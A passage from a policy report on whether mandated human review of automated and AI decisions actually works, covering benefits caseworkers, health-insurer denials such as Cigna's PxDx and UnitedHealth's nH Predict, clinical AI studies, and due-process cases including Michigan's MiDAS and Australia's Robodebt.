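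Field evidence suggests that many reviewers never make a judgement. British employers who used automated recruitment tools mostly told the ICO that a manager made the decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on candidates the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button. Unsuccessful candidates may therefore get no human review, even when the successful candidate in the same competition does.

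Organisations' own accounts are more encouraging. According to a government survey in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. But the recruiting employers also believed they were reviewing, so the survey is better evidence of what organisations intend than of what reviewers do when they are tired and have many files to check.

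Rare errors are particularly hard to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but if the effect carries over, reviewers will miss a larger share of a system's errors as the system improves.

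These studies show that a rule-maker can't assume a catch rate of 60% merely because a person with authority is present. They don't show that review is useless, and none tested trained caseworkers who had the full file and 20 minutes per case.

### How many errors reviewers add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

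The average combines two opposite results that matter for review. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The bird experts seem to have known when to trust the AI over themselves.

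The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. More tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews, where human intervention does harm on average. For example, if the office's system improved until only 1% of its refusals were wrong, it would make 30 errors a month. Caseworkers who still caught 60% of those errors and wrongly reversed 2% of the correct refusals would fix 18 errors and add 59, raising the total from 30 to 71. The review would lose about $42,500 a month.

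There are two reasons not to abandon review on this evidence. First, the person and the AI in a typical experiment have the same information, whereas a caseworker can telephone the claimant's employer. Her decision may then be better than the system's even if her judgement is worse. Second, experiments that count right answers treat all mistakes alike. A reviewer who makes several small errors but prevents one wrongful eviction may lower the score and still be worth having.

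Both reasons favour making inquiries about a few grave cases over giving every file a second reading.

### Too few people to review

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that his agency could no longer keep a human in the AI loop. After cuts to staff and contractors, he said, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

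Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not decisions on farm loans or food aid. He would let an agent run without human oversight only if it had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks and managed the risks well. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposing view at the same event. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what follows.

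Still, an agency that can't staff the review of its security tools may also struggle to staff the review of its benefit claims. If the use is high-impact, OMB's rules would require the agency to find the reviewers, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. The agency might instead keep the review in name only and give reviewers less time for each claim.

Suppose the benefits office loses most of its reviewers, leaving 100 hours a month instead of 1,000. Spending two minutes on every file would be worth between $12,500 and $15,500 on the earlier figures. The office could instead spend 20 minutes on each of 300 files. If it picks them at random, they will contain 15 errors, and the caseworkers will catch nine. But if it can find 300 files of which a quarter are wrong, the caseworkers will catch 45 of the 75 errors and reverse four or five correct refusals. The net gain would be about $61,000,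 nearly as much as from reviewing everything, in a tenth of the staff time.

The office would have to test whether any trigger can pick files that well, and confident errors would still get through. The other 2,700 people would also receive a refusal that no human had considered. In Britain, the office would have to treat those refusals as automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards, which is more honest than claiming that someone reviewed them in two minutes.

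The harm from delay depends on who waits. If the office holds only refusals for review, approved claimants get their money on time, and those whom it correctly refuses lose nothing by hearing a week later. Delay does more harm if the office takes the reviewers from its ordinary staff. If an approval takes half an hour to process, 1,000 hours of review in a month means 2,000 fewer approvals that month, and the families affected wait longer so that other people's refusals are more accurate.

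### Blame, and ways to test the reviewers

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the organisation that designed the arrangement, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the blame falls on the person nearest to it, who often had little control over what it did.

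The two-minute review fits this description. If the caseworkers catch 20% of the errors, the other 120 wrongful refusals go out each month with a caseworker's name on them. An inquiry would find that she had the file, the training and the authority to say no, but it might not examine who decided that two minutes was enough. Responsibility should follow control, so the manager who sets the workload should answer for errors that nobody could have found in the time allowed. It is fair to hold a caseworker responsible for missing a payslip that the system counted twice if she had 20 minutes and the payslips in front of her.

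Managers can also test whether the review works. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could plant files with known errors among the real ones, as long as it removes them before any letters go out. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. But planted errors measure a team better than an individual. If one caseworker receives seven planted files in a month and catches four, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The planted errors must also resemble the system's actual mistakes, and the office can't plant a kind of mistake it doesn't know about.

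Written reasons help a later auditor see what the reviewer looked at, especially if the reviewer has to name the document that settled the question. They are weaker evidence if the reviewer can copy the AI's explanation or have a chatbot write one. To avoid the effect that Beck and colleagues found, an office should ask for a reason whether the reviewer confirms or reverses a refusal.

Many organisations track the override rate, which is how often reviewers change the system's output. A rate close to zero is a warning if other evidence shows that the system makes mistakes. A higher rate does not by itself show that reviewers are catching those mistakes. In the example, the careful caseworkers reverse 147 of 3,000 refusals, or 4.9%. A caseworker who reversed 150 at random would have a rate of 5%, but would fix only seven or eight errors and create more than 140. If managers set a target for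 the rate, staff can meet it by reversing decisions without reading the cases.

Green proposes "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the proposed human review works, and submit both to public scrutiny. This asks more of agencies than any of the laws above, but a small test could provide the evidence. The benefits office could take 100 past refusals that proved wrong and 200 that proved right, remove the outcomes, and give them to its caseworkers with the system's recommendations and as much time as they would have in practice. At 20 minutes each, the 300 files would take 100 hours. If the caseworkers caught only 20 of the 100 errors, the office would know before launch that its review wouldn't protect claimants.

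## Health: diagnosis, treatment and coverage

A licence shows that a doctor is competent, but a doctor reviewing an AI's output can still lack the patient's record, enough time or the freedom to disagree, just as a benefits caseworker can. This limits human review even in medicine, where qualified review looks easiest to require because reviewers already need a licence. How much it matters depends on whether the AI advises a patient, supports a clinician, or helps decide who receives care and who pays for it.

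| Use | What a wrong answer can do | How soon the error shows | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a patient | Falsely reassure her, or send her to hospital for nothing | Often only when the illness gets worse | A wasted trip costs a day, but late treatment may fail |
| Support to a clinician | Lead to the wrong drug, a missed disease or a needless operation | Minutes for an allergic reaction, years for a missed tumour | Doctors can stop most drugs but can't reverse most operations |
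| Coverage decision | Leave a bill unpaid, or stop care | At once, by letter, though the reason may stay hidden | An insurer can refund a bill but can't restore lost weeks of rehabilitation |

### Advice that no clinician sees

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations and stayed for three weeks. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what the chatbot had told him.

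A language model that identifies medical conditions well on its own may not help people identify them. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who consulted them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others overlooked the right suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing a model alone would still not reveal this kind of failure.

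The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a medical device, but it doesn't enforce its requirements against some low-risk software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's newest guidance on decision support adds little about software for patients. A narrower California law, sponsored by the California Medical Association, prohibits chatbots from misleading patients into thinking they are talking to a licensed professional.

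No company could have a doctor read every AI answer before the patient sees it, and a person with chest pain shouldn't wait for that review. Clinicians can review a sample of conversations afterwards, and the system can send people with warning signs straight to emergency care.

### How a doctor's review keeps software outside device law

When the user is a clinician, American device law depends partly on whether she can check the software's reasoning. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

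1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

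The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the supplier explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm and which patients the data came from. The output should also show any missing or unexpected data about the individual patient.

In the agency's examples, a small change can turn software into a device. A program that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions becomes a device if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't, because the doctor probably wouldn't have time to check its reasoning.

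The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced the revision on 29 January. The main change is that the FDA now won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Previously, software had to give a list of options to stay outside device law, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency also moved its limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington concludes that this move leaves the agency's approach unchanged, and that companies still don't know exactly which decisions count as time-critical.

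Allowing a single recommendation makes sense when a list would contain one sensible drug and four poor ones, but it also removes the alternatives that might have made a busy doctor stop and think. The FDA warns in the guidance about automation bias, which it expects to be worse when a decision is urgent.

The larger weakness is that the legal test concerns what the supplier intends the software to enable, not what doctors do with it. Suppose the hospital from the first section buys a program that recommends drug doses and shows the guideline behind each one. The program can stay outside device law even if the doctors never open the guideline. The regulator then does not check the product because doctors could review its recommendations, but nobody has to show that they do. A hospital could check by comparing how often its doctors open the guideline with how often they accept the dose.

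### Who may refuse to pay for care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is "medically necessary" before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The decision-maker must also consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law still allows insurers to use AI to help review requests and to automate approvals.

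Other states have followed with different wording.

| State law | In force from | Limit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | May not make an adverse decision, even partly |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | May not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | May not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |

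Nebraska's wording is the weakest, because an insurer can satisfy it by adding a second reason or a signature. Arizona's describes the review itself, so compliance is harder to fake. None of these laws sets a minimum review time per case. They also don't cover many patients, because federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves or to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide federal health insurance to older and disabled people.

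Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other professional with suitable expertise review a denial before issuing it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care on that prediction alone.

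CMS is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, which seldom requires approval before care. Its WISeR pilot began in six states on 1 January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they lose revenue when their clinicians approve doubtful requests. The pilot excludes emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay, where a wrong denial could do the most harm.

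### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna had licensed doctors sign its denials, but they did almost no review. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a system called PxDx compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed the mismatches in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000.

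Cigna's 300,000 PxDx denials would take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Four minutes is the time Cigna's dashboards allowed for a request to approve care in advance, and some of the company's medical directors complained that it was too short, according to a ProPublica report republished by the doctors' group PNHP.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

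Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment of routine claims. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after patients receive care, so they don't deny anyone treatment. This timing makes an error easier to undo, but that does little for patients who pay the bill and never appeal.

A duty to review denials properly makes each one cost the insurer money, which can make small claims not worth denying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. If Cigna had done that for every nerve test, the reviews would have cost more than they saved, and it would have had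 a reason to keep paying for the tests. Alan Muney, who led the team that designed PxDx, defends the system, saying that unneeded tests raise costs for everyone and that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. That may be true of some tests, but an insurer confident in its list could publish it, so that doctors knew before ordering a test that the patient might have to pay.

Patients have sued in California and Connecticut. The California court dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", which is a reason for legislators to define such systems by what they do. In August 2026, the two sides agreed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that, if the judge approves, the patients will have until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, and arguments on that request will end in March 2027.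 The court had already set a trial for 30 November 2027. No court has ruled on whether the 1.2-second reviews were lawful.

### nH Predict and the promise of a physician

An error in coverage does more harm when the patient still needs the care. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*). A patient who can't afford to stay may go home too early and never recover her ability to walk, even if she later wins an appeal.

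Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. The program compares a patient with about six million others in its database and predicts how many days of care she will need. In 2023, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to internal documents that Potter cites. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. A reviewer under such a target would have very little authority to depart from the prediction, even with a licence and access to the patient's record.

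A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth company, said that the tool guides families and providers on the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations but admits that Lokken's plan didn't cover his care after the denial.

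The plaintiffs allege that 90% of the challenged denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure, the best-known number in the case, is not the program's error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

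Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans together refused advance approval 3.2 million times in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. That means at least 307,000 refusals were reversed, or nearly one in ten, and patients may have left other mistakes unchallenged. Some reversals reflect new evidence rather than a bad first decision, and the figures don't separate decisions that involved AI.

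The lawsuit is proceeding on contract claims, not on any rule about AI. The judge held that federal law displaced several of the state claims, but he let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The company didn't have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company may have changed other policies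 at the same time.

In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class status and set 6 December 2027 as the trial-ready date. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), from 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its answer and extended one deadline. Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September, so the later dates have probably moved too.

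### When the signature makes the answer worse

Coverage denials are a good candidate for mandatory human review because insurers profit from them. The case for requiring it is weaker in diagnosis, where the doctor and the AI supplier both want the right answer and an AI system may now be more likely than the doctor to find it.

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has AI models play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. The study tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (Park, 2026), the system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while generalist doctors diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

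Suppose the law required one of those generalists to approve each of the system's diagnoses. In 100 of the very hard cases, the system would get 17 wrong. If she rejected nine of those and found the right answer in three, the number of correct diagnoses would rise from 83 to 86. But if she also replaced four correct diagnoses with wrong ones, it would fall to 82. To improve on the system's results, she would have to spoil fewer than three of its 83 correct diagnoses, which is a demanding standard for someone who solves a third of such cases herself.

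The study doesn't show that hospitals should remove doctors from diagnosis. The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test didn't establish any effect on patients. Real patients forget symptoms, misdescribe pain and refuse tests. The study also compared the AI with generalists, although specialists or teams usually handle such cases. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative.

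Trials of doctors working with AI have given mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it, but the doctors who could use it underestimated it and mostly didn't follow its suggestions.

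Doctors can also follow AI advice too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which some doctors received AI advice containing deliberate errors. All the doctors had training in using AI, but those given the flawed advice scored 73%, against 85% for those whose advice did not contain the errors. A doctor's sign-off can therefore fail because the doctor accepts bad advice or because the doctor rejects good advice, and telling doctors to be more sceptical would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

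*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) suggests a better way to divide the work between clinicians and AI. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, an AI system checked clinicians' decisions, instead of clinicians checking the AI's, and interrupted them only when it found a possible problem. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the study. Fewer recorded errors also don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

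The Swedish MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women, used AI to assign lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach cut the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports using fewer second readings but does not support removing radiologists entirely.

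### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how far a state can reduce human review step by step. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system asks patients about their condition and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers them to a doctor. It may not prescribe new drugs, and the list excludes opioids and other drugs prone to abuse.

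Under the pilot's rules, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before they take effect. The system can then issue renewals in that class by itself, and doctors check its work afterwards. Starting with renewals is sensible, because another clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually tolerated it. Waiting is also risky, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke before her request is reviewed.

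Whether 250 reviews are enough depends on how rare the dangerous errors are. If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Over 100,000 renewals, that would be about 1,200 errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will include none of them. A drug class may also include 20 drugs, which leaves about a dozen reviews for each.

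Random checks afterwards have the same limit. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would on average contain one dangerous renewal every two months. Doctors would find more by checking cases where something had changed, such as a new drug, a recent hospital stay or a worse kidney test result, and by following up patients who later needed emergency care. The state should also be able to return a class of drugs to prior review if errors appear or the company changes the model.

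### Which health decisions need review first

The case for human review before a decision takes effect is strongest when an insurer wants to refuse or end care that a patient still needs. The insurer gains from a wrong refusal, the harm to the patient may be permanent, and few patients appeal. The reviewer needs the medical record and must not be held to any target tied to the algorithm's prediction. Existing care should continue during the review, because otherwise the delay has the same effect as a refusal. Insurers can issue approvals automatically and check a sample for fraud and for treatment that could harm the patient.

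Refusals to pay for care that the patient has already received are less urgent. An insurer could check a large random sample of them each month and, when it finds a faulty rule, repay everyone the rule affected without waiting for appeals. That would help more patients than having a doctor sign every denial letter. A state that still wants a doctor to decide each case should require evidence that the doctor opened the file.

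Clinicians should also review AI recommendations before operating, stopping life-sustaining treatment or starting a drug with serious risks. The trials give less support to a rule that any doctor may overrule any AI diagnosis. When a generalist and a well-tested system disagree about a grave case, consulting a specialist or running a further test will usually settle the question better than deferring to either. In an emergency such as sepsis, staff may have to act on the AI's warning and review it minutes later.

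Sampling suits advice to patients, low-risk administrative work such as appointment reminders, and routine renewals once a staged test has covered enough cases. A hospital can reduce prior review of other uses in the same way as Utah, but only after measuring what its reviewers catch, because it would learn nothing about the system from 250 approvals by doctors who barely looked at the output.

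## Due process: when a person must decide before the decision takes effect

A person whose government stops her benefit can rely on the constitution, while a patient whose insurer refuses to pay relies mostly on a contract and some insurance rules. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without *due process of law*. This usually requires the government, at a minimum, to tell the person what it proposes to do and why, give her a chance to answer, and have someone impartial decide. Other countries have similar rules, often called natural justice or procedural fairness.

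The hard question is whether the person affected can respond before a decision takes effect or only afterwards. American courts settled the main principles in the 1970s, in two benefits cases that did not involve computers.

### Three reviewers and no hearing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New Yorkers who had lost, or were about to lose, their welfare payments. The city's procedure would satisfy many of today's rules on human review. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility first discussed them with the recipient, then needed a supervisor's agreement to proceed. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record, and could add a written statement. Up to three people considered each case before the payments stopped, but the recipient could get a full hearing only afterward.

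The Court held that this was not enough, because the recipient could never speak to the official who made the final decision. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could not be trusted to present their side. If a recipient wanted a hearing, the government had to hold it before stopping her payments. She could give evidence in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official had to state the reasons and evidence for the decision and could not have taken part in the earlier decision.

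The city would have repaid everything if a recipient won later, so in principle its errors were reversible. But a destitute person might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the search for food and rent would leave her less able to fight the decision. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were not entitled to the money, and that many could never pay it back. The majority accepted that this would happen but thought the recipients' need mattered more.

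### The three factors and an automated cut-off

Six years later, the Court refused to extend this right to disability benefits. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
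3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

These three factors are nearly the same as the quantities in the expected-loss formula. The first covers the harm done while an error stands and the loss that remains after it is corrected. The second covers the chance of error and the share of errors that review would catch, and the third is the cost of the review.

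George Eldridge had received a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply in writing before his payments stopped. The Court thought this was enough because disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so recipients were more likely to have other income, and because the decisions turned mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. The weak point was that recipients waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed. On such cases, Powell wrote that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

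The parties also disagreed about the error rate. One side cited the 58.6% reversal rate for reconsidered decisions that people appealed, and the other cited the overall reversal rate of only 3.3%. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

An agency that uses an AI system to cut off benefits could estimate all three factors. Suppose the system proposes to end payments of $800 a month to each of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are still eligible. The agency offers everyone a hearing, which costs $300 and takes a month, and keeps paying those who ask for one until it is over. Ninety of the eligible people and 210 of the ineligible ask for a hearing, and the hearings correct 80% of the errors in their cases. The agency spends $90,000 on hearings and $168,000 on payments to ineligible people, and prevents 72 wrongful cut-offs at about $3,600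 each.

That expense is worthwhile if a cut-off would lead to an eviction, which cost $40,000 in the earlier example, but not if the recipient can live on savings and would lose only $1,500 before the agency corrects the mistake. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* therefore reach different results mainly because the recipients' other resources differ.

Greater accuracy is also a legitimate reason to offer fewer hearings, provided the agency has measured accuracy for different groups of people. If the system wrongly flagged only ten people in 1,000, and the same shares asked for hearings, preventing each wrongful cut-off would cost almost $36,000. A hearing beforehand would still be worthwhile for people who would lose their homes, but for few others. If all ten errors fell on the 40 part-time workers in the batch, however, a quarter of those workers would wrongly lose their income. The agency could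 offer them hearings and skip most other hearings.

When software makes decisions, some safeguards are also worth more than their benefit to a single claimant. Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that examining a program's code may cost too much for one claimant's case, but that finding a fault can correct decisions about many others. A court that counts only the claimant's benefit will undervalue the examination.

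### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. When an employer reported a worker's wages as a quarterly total, the system could spread them evenly across every week of the quarter, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost her job appeared to have earned money while claiming benefits.

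When the system found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with about ten days to reply, often to an online account she had stopped checking after finding work. If she did not reply, the system could automatically record a finding of fraud and issue the demand. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so an alleged overpayment of $5,000 became a debt of $25,000 before interest. The agency could then take money from her wages and tax refunds. Claimants had a right to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline.

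Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports the state's own review of the system's fraud findings. Of 40,195 findings that the system made alone up to August 2015, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of staff involvement. Even so, the 44% error rate shows that some staff involvement does not by itself prevent frequent errors.

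Fraud also requires intent, which a difference between two wage records can't show. Even a human reviewer with only those records would have had to ask the claimant, and the questionnaire was a poor way to do that if the claimant never received it.

A federal appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) that claimants could pursue due process claims against agency officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state itself, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. Michigan's legislature has barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer detected a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. If the agency follows that wording, it can't issue fraud findings automatically or have an employee quickly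 approve the system's findings.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with income averaging on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the yearly income in tax records with the fortnightly income people had reported while receiving benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system could divide the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt.

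Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 each fortnight and owes A$5,525, when in fact she owes nothing. To prove this, she may have to find payslips from several years ago. Previously, staff had checked many such mismatches with employers themselves.

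The scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, which draws on the official inquiry. At the scheme's peak in 2017, the government sent 20,000 notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the later class action, twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives.

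If each review took 20 minutes, reviewing 20,000 notices a week would have required about 180 full-time staff. At an assumed A$100,000 each, they would have cost A$18 million a year. The inquiry put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, although officials had expected it to save money. The reviewers would also have needed payslips and the authority to reject the averaging method. Staff who only checked the arithmetic would have approved most of the false debts, because the arithmetic was usually correct.

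The government accepted in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022 and the refunded or cancelled debts. The A$475 million averages A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. People who want an individual assessment may not be paid until mid-2028 or later, up to 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

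### What Australia has changed since

A second failure came to light after the inquiry reported. In 2022, Australia's parliament changed the law on job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks. Officials had been obliged to reduce or cancel these people's payments, but now had to consider each person's circumstances before deciding whether to do so. Nobody updated the computer system. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024, and cancelled another 45 people's payments after that.

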